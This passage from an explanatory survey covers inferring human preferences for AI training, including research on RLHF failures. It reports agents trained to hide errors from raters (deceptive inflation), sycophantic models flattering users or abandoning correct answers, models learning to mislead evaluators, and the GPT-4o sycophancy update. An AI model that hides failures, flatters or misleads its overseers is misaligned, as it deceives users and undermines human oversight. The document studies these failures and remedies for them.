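The Boltzmann rule is an assumption of this kind. Under it, people are more likely to take better actions, which rules out the player who wants to lose. But its formula doesn't settle whether apparent mistakes are real ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists derive the same formula for a person who always chooses optimally but knows things the observer doesn't. If a user picks the longer answer 27 per cent of the time, those picks could be slips, which an assistant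 should correct, or the user could have good private reasons for them, which it should respect.

A more specific assumption about how people err helps if it is right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and compared an observer who knew the kind with one who always assumed the Boltzmann rule. The harm from assuming the wrong model was much greater than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid world sees only the nearby reward and walks to it. The Boltzmann observer concludes that this reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one further away.

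Irrationality sometimes made values easier to infer when the observer knew what form it took. For example, an observer can learn how large the reward gaps are from mistaken choices between options of similar value, but not from the choices of someone who never errs.

Developers can also look for situations where the error should disappear. In the flattery example, they could show raters the same two answers as replies to a stranger, so that neither answer flatters them. If the raters then picked the accurate answer 73 per cent of the time, the gap would be 1 and the pull of flattery 1.4. This assumes that the raters value accuracy equally in both settings, which the comparisons alone cannot confirm.

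### Do we need the one true reward function?

A reward function is *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data from people who follow the assumed choice model would not be enough to single it out. We don't need to know which reward function is true if the same action is best under every one that fits the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They work out which changes to a reward function would leave the data the same, and which would leave a decision the same. The data are sufficient for the decision if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the decision the same.

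Error-free comparisons fail this test when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person prefers C to B and B to A. The values of A, B and C could be 0, 1 and 3, or 0, 2 and 3. A gamble with equal chances of A and C is worth 1.5 in both cases, so the person should choose the gamble over B in the first case and B in the second. Noisy comparisons that follow the Boltzmann rule are more informative, because the frequency of each choice reveals the difference in value between the options. If people compare all possible fragments of behaviour, including single steps, their choice frequencies determine the reward of every possible step exactly. This result requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form.

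Demonstrations leave more of the reward function undetermined. Suppose a driver often takes a mountain road that is clear on half of all days and foggy on the rest, and we infer that the trip is worth 5 on average. A clear trip could be worth 10 and a foggy one 0, or the reverse if the driver prefers fog. Both reward functions lead to the same recommendations as long as the weather follows the same pattern. But in a month when the road is always foggy, the trip is worth 0 under the first function and 10 under the second.

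Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When actions have different effects in a new environment, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign those actions any average value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) confirms this for the standard choice models. Ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the observer learned the reward, but is not guaranteed to be harmless in a different one. This is a serious limitation, because a main reason for learning a reward function instead of copying behaviour is to use it in new situations.

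Combining kinds of evidence helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other does not. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so observing people in several environments is more promising. If the mountain road were clear on 90 per cent of days, the trip would be worth 9 to a driver who likes clear weather and 1 to a driver who loves fog, so their behaviour could differ. But observing more environments would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the player who wants to lose and is bad at losing makes the same moves in every environment as the one who wants to win.

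The test gives only a yes-or-no answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how large an error the ambiguity could cause. They take every reward function that fits the feedback and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error. In their example, a simulated person values three kinds of object on a road, and the task is to estimate how much more that person likes always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that still fit give differences from −0.62 to 1.02.

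The method's estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most existing methods choose an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback, which could give an error of 1.64. The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback are not enough to determine which policy the person prefers. The method does not assign probabilities to the reward functions, but it can still be confidently wrong in the same way as a Bayesian observer, because the true reward function may be outside the set that fits the feedback if flattery distorts that feedback.

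### How accurate does the choice model have to be?

No choice model will be exactly right, so we need to know how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. They study maximum likelihood, which picks the single best-fitting reward function instead of computing a full posterior.

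The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model of the person, the true model can be as close to the assumed one as we like and the inferred reward can still be very wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. But the proof relies on a very strange person, who is unusually likely to take exactly the recorded actions and not nearly identical ones. For example, such a driver might often turn the wheel by 12.3 degrees but hardly ever by 12.4.

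The encouraging result excludes people like this:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising some reward makes an option less attractive, raising it further never makes the option more attractive. Under this condition, halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. In the flattery example, the assumed model predicts flattering picks 27 per cent of the time instead of 60, so the divergence is large and the limit on the error is too.

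Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also tested this with a policy trained to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved their assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards how people really played. This was a fairly easy test, because the only unknown was the position of the landing pad.

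Skalse and Abate are less optimistic. They object that two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to very different behaviour, that usually more than one reward function fits best, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds in practice. They also find that the standard choice models tolerate some errors, but that even a mild error about how much people discount the future, or about how actions affect the world, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

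This can happen with discounting. Suppose a person discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step and is indifferent between 1 point now and some reward 100 steps later. The later reward must be worth 1/0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 169 points. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 would infer that it is worth only about 2.7 points.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give a guarantee for errors of this kind, but its limit is divided by one minus each discount factor. Factors of 0.95 and 0.99 multiply the limit by 2,000, so the guarantee is weak for decisions with distant consequences. Comparisons between finished chatbot answers largely avoid the problem because the rater judges the whole answer at once, but raters can still make other errors, such as preferring answers that flatter them.

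### Are people's preferences stable enough to learn?

All of these methods assume that the reward function and the person's way of choosing stay the same. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero over time. A system that recommends whatever the viewer last chose will then do almost as well as the viewer. But it may learn nothing else about the viewer's preferences, because someone who always watches thrillers might love them or might like every genre equally, and watching them choose for longer would not show which.

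The result is better if the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule and the viewer's estimates of each genre's value gradually become correct. The system can then infer the value of every genre from how often the viewer chooses it, and its average error shrinks towards zero. Again, the system learns the full set of values only because the viewer keeps making suboptimal choices in a known pattern.

People may not have a settled view to discover when they make moral judgements. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked participants to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the choices in ten sessions over two weeks. The consistency of people's answers was related to how long they took and, more strongly, to how difficult they found the choice.

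People can change their answers without changing their values. Someone with fixed values and a reward gap of 1 between two options picks the preferred one 73 per cent of the time, so if asked twice, they will give different answers 39 per cent of the time. The 68 per cent repeat rate in the small study described earlier is what fixed values would produce if people picked the answer they preferred 80 per cent of the time.

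The design of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) can help separate the two explanations. Participants also allocated kidneys, between patients who differed in eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the choices appeared twice within each of five sessions. People should contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions if their answers are only noisy, but more often between sessions if their values are changing. Memory complicates this comparison, since people may repeat an answer they gave a few minutes earlier.

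Random noise cannot explain every change in people's answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An observer could treat the first answer as a mistake or the second as the result of persuasion, and the choices alone don't show which interpretation is right.

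### Should preferences be the target at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that these difficulties come from treating preferences as basic. On this view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or kindness, and may do so differently in different contexts. A reward function records the resulting preference but leaves out the reasons for it.

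A reward function also requires every pair of options to be comparable. Suppose someone cannot choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician. If the two careers were tied, a slightly higher salary for doctors would decide the choice. For many people it would not, which suggests they have no single scale for ranking the two. The Bradley-Terry model would turn an even split of choices into equal rewards, whether the options were tied or incomparable.

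Tan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They think a general-purpose assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. If those standards required accuracy, the accurate answer would count as better even if a rater sincerely preferred flattery. Developers would then ask raters which answer is more accurate rather than which one they like.

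This would remove some errors, because a rater who enjoys flattery may still recognise which answer is accurate. But a rater who misses a false claim will misjudge an answer's accuracy as well as its appeal, so the observer still needs a model of that mistake. The approach also risks paternalism, because people's choices limit how far developers can impose their own idea of what is good for users. An agreed standard protects users only if the agreement is real.

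The best practical defence of preferences is that models of them can predict what people will do in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust describe how economists inferred Danish consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. That tax had varied little, so past data could not show directly the effect of a lower one. The model predicted that lowering the new-car tax and raising the petrol tax would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. In a second example, Google Maps learned a reward function for routes from 110 million trips, and the quality of its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent.

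The Danish result is a prediction from a model that assumes rational choice, while the Google Maps result is a measured improvement. Both applications need preferences to be stable enough to predict the choices in question, but not basic or permanent. Tan and colleagues could accept both because they concern cars and journeys, where people routinely trade time against money or distance. The equivalent trade-off is much harder to specify for someone who asks an assistant about a frightening diagnosis and wants both honesty and comfort.

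## What happens when raters are flattered or cannot see everything?

Unlike the flattered raters in the earlier example, people who rate an AI agent often cannot see everything they are judging. The agent runs commands and reads web pages in the background, and the raters see only a log or a final answer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards in that case.

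In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then stop, try to install CUDA (a package that depends on the driver) with ordinary logging, or try to install it with a command that suppresses error messages. Installing both is worth 11 points and installing only the driver is worth 1. A failed attempt at CUDA brings the total to −4, or −5 if the agent hid the error.

Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Its average value is (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 with ordinary logging and (11 − 5)/2 = 3 with hidden errors. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. If raters think the two explanations are equally likely, they value that log at −2, the average of −5 and 1. They therefore value an attempt with hidden errors at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, more than the 3.5 for ordinary logging, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors.

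An agent shows what Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation* when, compared with the best policy, its policy looks better to raters and leads them to overestimate its results more.

More suspicious raters can prevent this. With these numbers, the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once raters think that a log mentioning only the driver is more than 83 per cent likely to conceal a failure. But suspicion can cause a second failure, *overjustification*, in which RLHF favours a policy with worse results because raters underestimate it less. Suppose an attempt succeeds only one time in ten, and raters are 90 per cent sure that a driver-only log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after the driver, but raters value that at −4.4. RLHF therefore trains it to make an attempt that will probably fail, with full logging, because raters prefer this even though stopping would be better.

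| After installing the driver, the agent | True value (50% success) | Value to raters (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Value to raters (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF selects a suboptimal policy, at least one of the two failures must occur, provided that the same events always look the same to raters. The result also applies to DPO, and it generously assumes that raters follow the Boltzmann rule given what they believe. The gap between true and apparent value would disappear if raters knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly. For example, they would know that if an agent always tries CUDA, a driver-only log means that a failure was hidden.

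### Modelling what raters believe

If developers know what raters believe an AI did, they can interpret approval as a judgement of that believed behaviour. In an early robotics experiment, people watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated hand because they thought it was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. The approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) would treat that approval as evidence that people value grasping.

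Their theory describes behaviour by the strength of the features a person cares about, such as accuracy and clarity. The value of an answer is the sum of each feature's strength times its worth. Raters use the same worths but apply them to the strengths they believe the answer has. Suppose raters give 3 points to an answer they think is accurate and clear, and 1 point to one they think is clear but wrong. Accuracy is then worth 2 points and clarity 1. If developers know that the first answer is actually wrong but the raters missed the error, they can score it 1 instead of 3.

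This would not work if raters believed every clear answer was accurate, because their scores would show only the combined value of accuracy and clarity. The raters' beliefs have to vary enough for developers to work out the value of every mix of features the system could produce. Developers also have to know what raters believe and what is true, and the truth is hard to know when an AI system's work is too difficult for people to check.

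Lang and Forré relax the first of these requirements. The assumed model of beliefs need not be exact if it is flexible enough to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, hoping that weighted sums of these will match the features people use. But a more flexible model has more unknowns, so it needs more varied evidence. Their work is theoretical and does not test the proposal.

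Lang and colleagues tested a simpler version on four small installation problems with simulated raters. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. A version that knew the raters' exact beliefs chose the right policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed on the first CUDA problem above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The raters' comparisons therefore cannot rule out a reward function that favours suppressing errors.

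### Flattery in the comparisons

Raters who can read the whole answer may still reward the wrong one, because they cannot check it or because they like being told they are right. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when users challenged its answers.

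To test whether human comparisons encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model in which the reward is a weighted sum of these features. This model predicted 71.3 per cent of new human choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

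Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify a small preference. If people choose the agreeable answer 56 per cent of the time, the reward gap is the logarithm of 56/44, or about 0.24. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^2.4, or about 11.

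Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

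Other people held the misconception, so the false answers did not flatter these raters. The raters had no internet access, and some could not tell which answer was true. Sycophancy can therefore enter the data when raters don't know which answer is true, as well as when they are flattered.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but picking the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced two kinds. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons were not its only source.

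### Convincing without being correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

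They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Approval rose after training in every case, but correctness hardly changed. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong output.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
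| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tried. People spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on those of the earlier models, so carelessness does not explain why they made more mistakes.

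A later check of the code weakened this evidence considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training program had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the policy usually could not learn to answer correctly. The reward models were given no story at all and therefore could not assess whether an answer was correct.

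Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned step by step, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the score rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two models, but they found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment had also been cut off.

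Wen and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They better support Lang and colleagues' concern about judging with partial information, because the reward models were not given the story, and the policy trained on their scores misled people who could read it but had only three minutes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product involved feedback from users instead of paid raters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

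In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the developers had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

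A small change in weights can make the combined reward favour flattery over honesty. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while users' ratings give the flattering answer 2 points more. If the main reward has 80 per cent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the main reward's share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

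OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive signals, a decision it later called wrong.

Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes, so the users' ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

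### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts, where there is often no fact to check. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used Reddit posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

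In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI system. Those who talked to the sycophantic system rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. In a 2025 preprint of the work, Cheng and colleagues report that people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher, both in this experiment and in one with imagined conflicts.

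Each participant saw only one kind of answer. A rater who compared a flattering answer with a frank one might notice the flattery and mark it down. The experiment is closer to thumbs-up feedback, where the person being flattered rates one answer at a time.

Making the answers warmer or more machine-like did not significantly change flattery's effect on people's judgements, and neither did telling them that the answer came from a person instead of an AI. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Labelling answers as AI-generated, or giving the system a colder tone, is therefore unlikely to protect users.

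### Flattery in newer models

In 2026 measurements, sycophancy was still common in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models were trained as assistants, but present in every version afterwards. Assistant training includes both imitating example answers and learning from comparisons, so the result does not show that comparisons alone are responsible.

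A model should sometimes change its answer when a user objects. Suppose users object to 90 per cent of wrong answers and 30 per cent of right ones. If a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, its confidence should fall to 57 per cent after an objection, and it should keep the answer. If it starts at 60 per cent, its confidence should fall to 33 per cent, and it should reconsider. A model should therefore give up firmly held answers less often than loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues found that when the user named an alternative, most of the models trained as assistants gave up both equally often.

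### Why more comparisons from the same raters do not help

Collecting more votes cancels out errors that point in different directions. If each rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two answers, a majority of five raters will choose it 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. If flattery lowers each rater's chance to 40 per cent, the majority of five will be right 32 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2 per cent.

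When raters favor flattery, as in the earlier example, more of their comparisons mislead the reward model in the same way. Lang and colleagues prove that when raters see only part of what the AI does, RLHF leads to the policy that looks best to them, even with unlimited comparisons. The reward models in an ensemble would all learn the same preference for flattery, so disagreement among them would neither reveal it nor prompt a comparison that tests it.

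### What can developers change?

The most direct remedy is to let raters see and check more. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues' correction also shows how much a judge's access to the evidence can matter, although they also changed what the policy could see.

Full checks are expensive, so developers might combine a few of them with many ordinary ratings. In the first CUDA example, raters score a hidden failure at −2 when they see only the log and at −5 when they see everything. An openly logged failure scores −4. If the reward model simply averages the scores for hidden failures, hiding a failure scores worse than logging it only when raters fully inspect more than two thirds of hidden failures. A few full checks would help more if developers used them to learn what raters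 miss and corrected the other ratings accordingly.

AI systems can help raters by finding errors or running tests. Sharma and colleagues tried something simpler and inserted a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the reward model scored. They then instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and kept the answer with the highest score. With the request, the reward model selected truthful answers somewhat more often than without it, but much less often than a perfect judge would have. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the request chose a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the perfect judge. Better judging could therefore have prevented most of these failures without changing the model that wrote the answers.

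Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity instead. Their detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly in earlier research on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. An AI helper that has learned from the same raters may also miss the errors they miss, so developers need to test it on errors that have already fooled people.

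Developers can also subtract a penalty for measured sycophancy, but the result depends on what they measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways researchers define sycophancy in order to measure it, and found that the research does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three forms of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The answers looked much alike, but the forms involved different internal processes and were strongest on different kinds of input. A penalty based on one kind of situation could therefore fail to reduce sycophancy in others. A penalty on all agreement would also penalize a model for agreeing with users who are right.

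OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help if people come to regret following flattering advice, but developers would have to ask how the advice turned out. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that measuring satisfaction by how often people return would reward flattery again.

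## Whose values does a score learned from many people represent?

Raters who see everything and resist flattery can still disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to them, and the other 40 per cent strongly prefer answer B, which is worth 10 to them. Each answer is worth 0 to people who prefer the other. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by log(60/40), or about 0.4. But B has the higher average value, at 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A.

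The comparisons would be the same if B were worth 10,000 to the minority, or 0.1. They record the order of each person's preferences but not the strength. (Taking an average also assumes that one person's 10 means ten times as much as another person's 1, which many economists and philosophers dispute.)

People's mistakes provide some of the missing information. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own values, the majority picks A only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. A then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, and B correctly ranks first. This effect is limited because nobody can pick B more than 100 per cent of the time. With a majority of 70 per cent, A would win 51 per cent of comparisons, even though its average value would be 0.7 and B's would be 3.

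### Measuring strength directly

The same problem arises when only one person's preferences matter. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe a developer choosing between two models. One fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100 points, and the other improves the wording of two other answers, worth 0.2 points each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only wins and losses can always choose the model the developer would prefer.

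Whitfill and Slocum ask raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgements, and each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on which answer was preferred. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had learned from amounts of money. The raters never had to pay the amounts they gave. To put different raters on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. If one rater cared ten times as much as another about every question, this step would remove the difference.

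*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses both what people choose and how quickly they choose it to estimate their average strength of preference. It assumes that evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce quick choices. Under that assumption, the estimate is unbiased even when people's preferences differ. But a choice may also be slow because the answers were long or the person was interrupted.

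### An accidental voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns not to mention the grant, which helps most users slightly and harms a few badly.

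With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. This is because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Predicted wins rise with reward, so an answer that wins more often gets a higher reward.

The Borda count is a voting rule with well-known weaknesses. Suppose we add an answer C to the opening example. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. The table shows each answer's average win rate when everyone always picks the answer they rank higher. In the last column, the majority pretends to prefer C to B.

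| Answer | A and B only | With C | With C, majority misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| C | – | 20% | 50% |

Adding C puts B ahead of A, even though nobody ranks C first or has changed their mind about A and B. In this case B has the higher average value, but a different C could have widened A's lead. The majority can put A back in first place by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model have an incentive to misreport.

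The learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also don't treat average value as an ideal, because it can cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which can be dangerous.

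### A distribution of scores for each answer

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, so the probability that A wins is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

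Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on a public Anthropic dataset. Raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward models' input did not include which instruction the rater had followed. They then used the models to score pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious rows of the table score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

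| Reward model | Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
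| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, which penalises answers that do well by one standard and badly by the other. Learning a distribution did not help by itself. The researchers did not train a policy on these scores, so the test does not show whether optimising for them would expose new errors.

The distributions can also show that a dataset mixes different standards. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, differences between answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness comparisons and 77 per cent for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

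However, knowing that people disagree about a response does not determine how to score it. Cautious scoring, for example, would probably not restore the Pell Grant information. Most students find it a slight nuisance and a few find it extremely valuable, so the low end of its score distribution reflects only the nuisance.

### Why more data does not remove the spread

The spread of these scores, like the large variance for puns in the earlier example, reflects disagreement between people rather than epistemic uncertainty. After ten comparisons between A and B in the opening example, the share of people who prefer A could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 90 per cent. After 10,000 comparisons, we know that share to within about one percentage point, but people are still split 60–40.

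An ensemble would not reveal this split, because with enough data its reward models would all converge on a score that 40 per cent of people reject. To explain the split, developers need a different kind of data, such as a record of who made each choice.

### Learning about individuals and groups together

Even with that record, most people supply too few comparisons to train a separate reward model for each of them. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* uses other people's choices to help estimate the preferences of those with little data. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) describes the standard form, in which each person has a weight for each feature of an option, such as price or travel time. These weights come from a normal distribution for the whole population, and the person's choices follow the Boltzmann rule. Fitting the model to everyone's choices shows what the average person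 values, how much people differ and which preferences tend to go together. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used this structure to infer individuals' moral principles and their groups' values from the Moral Machine, an online survey of dilemmas about driverless cars.

For a single weight, the estimate for one person is a compromise:

estimate = ω × (person's own data) + (1 − ω) × (group average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

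Here τ² is how much the weight varies between people, and V is the uncertainty left by the person's own data. Suppose the group average is 0.4, τ² is 1, and a new rater's few comparisons suggest a weight of 2 with a V of 3. Then ω is 1/4 and the estimated weight is 0.8. If further comparisons still suggest 2 but reduce V to 1/3, ω rises to 3/4 and the estimated weight to 1.6.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this formula to ratings that 1,394 people gave chatbot answers on a scale from 0 to 100. A shared reward model scored the answers, and the method learned to convert its scores into each person's ratings, since people use rating scales differently. The typical error was 25.5 points with one conversion for everyone and 23.7 with a separate conversion for each person. The formula's compromise between the two reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6 per cent less than with the shared conversion.

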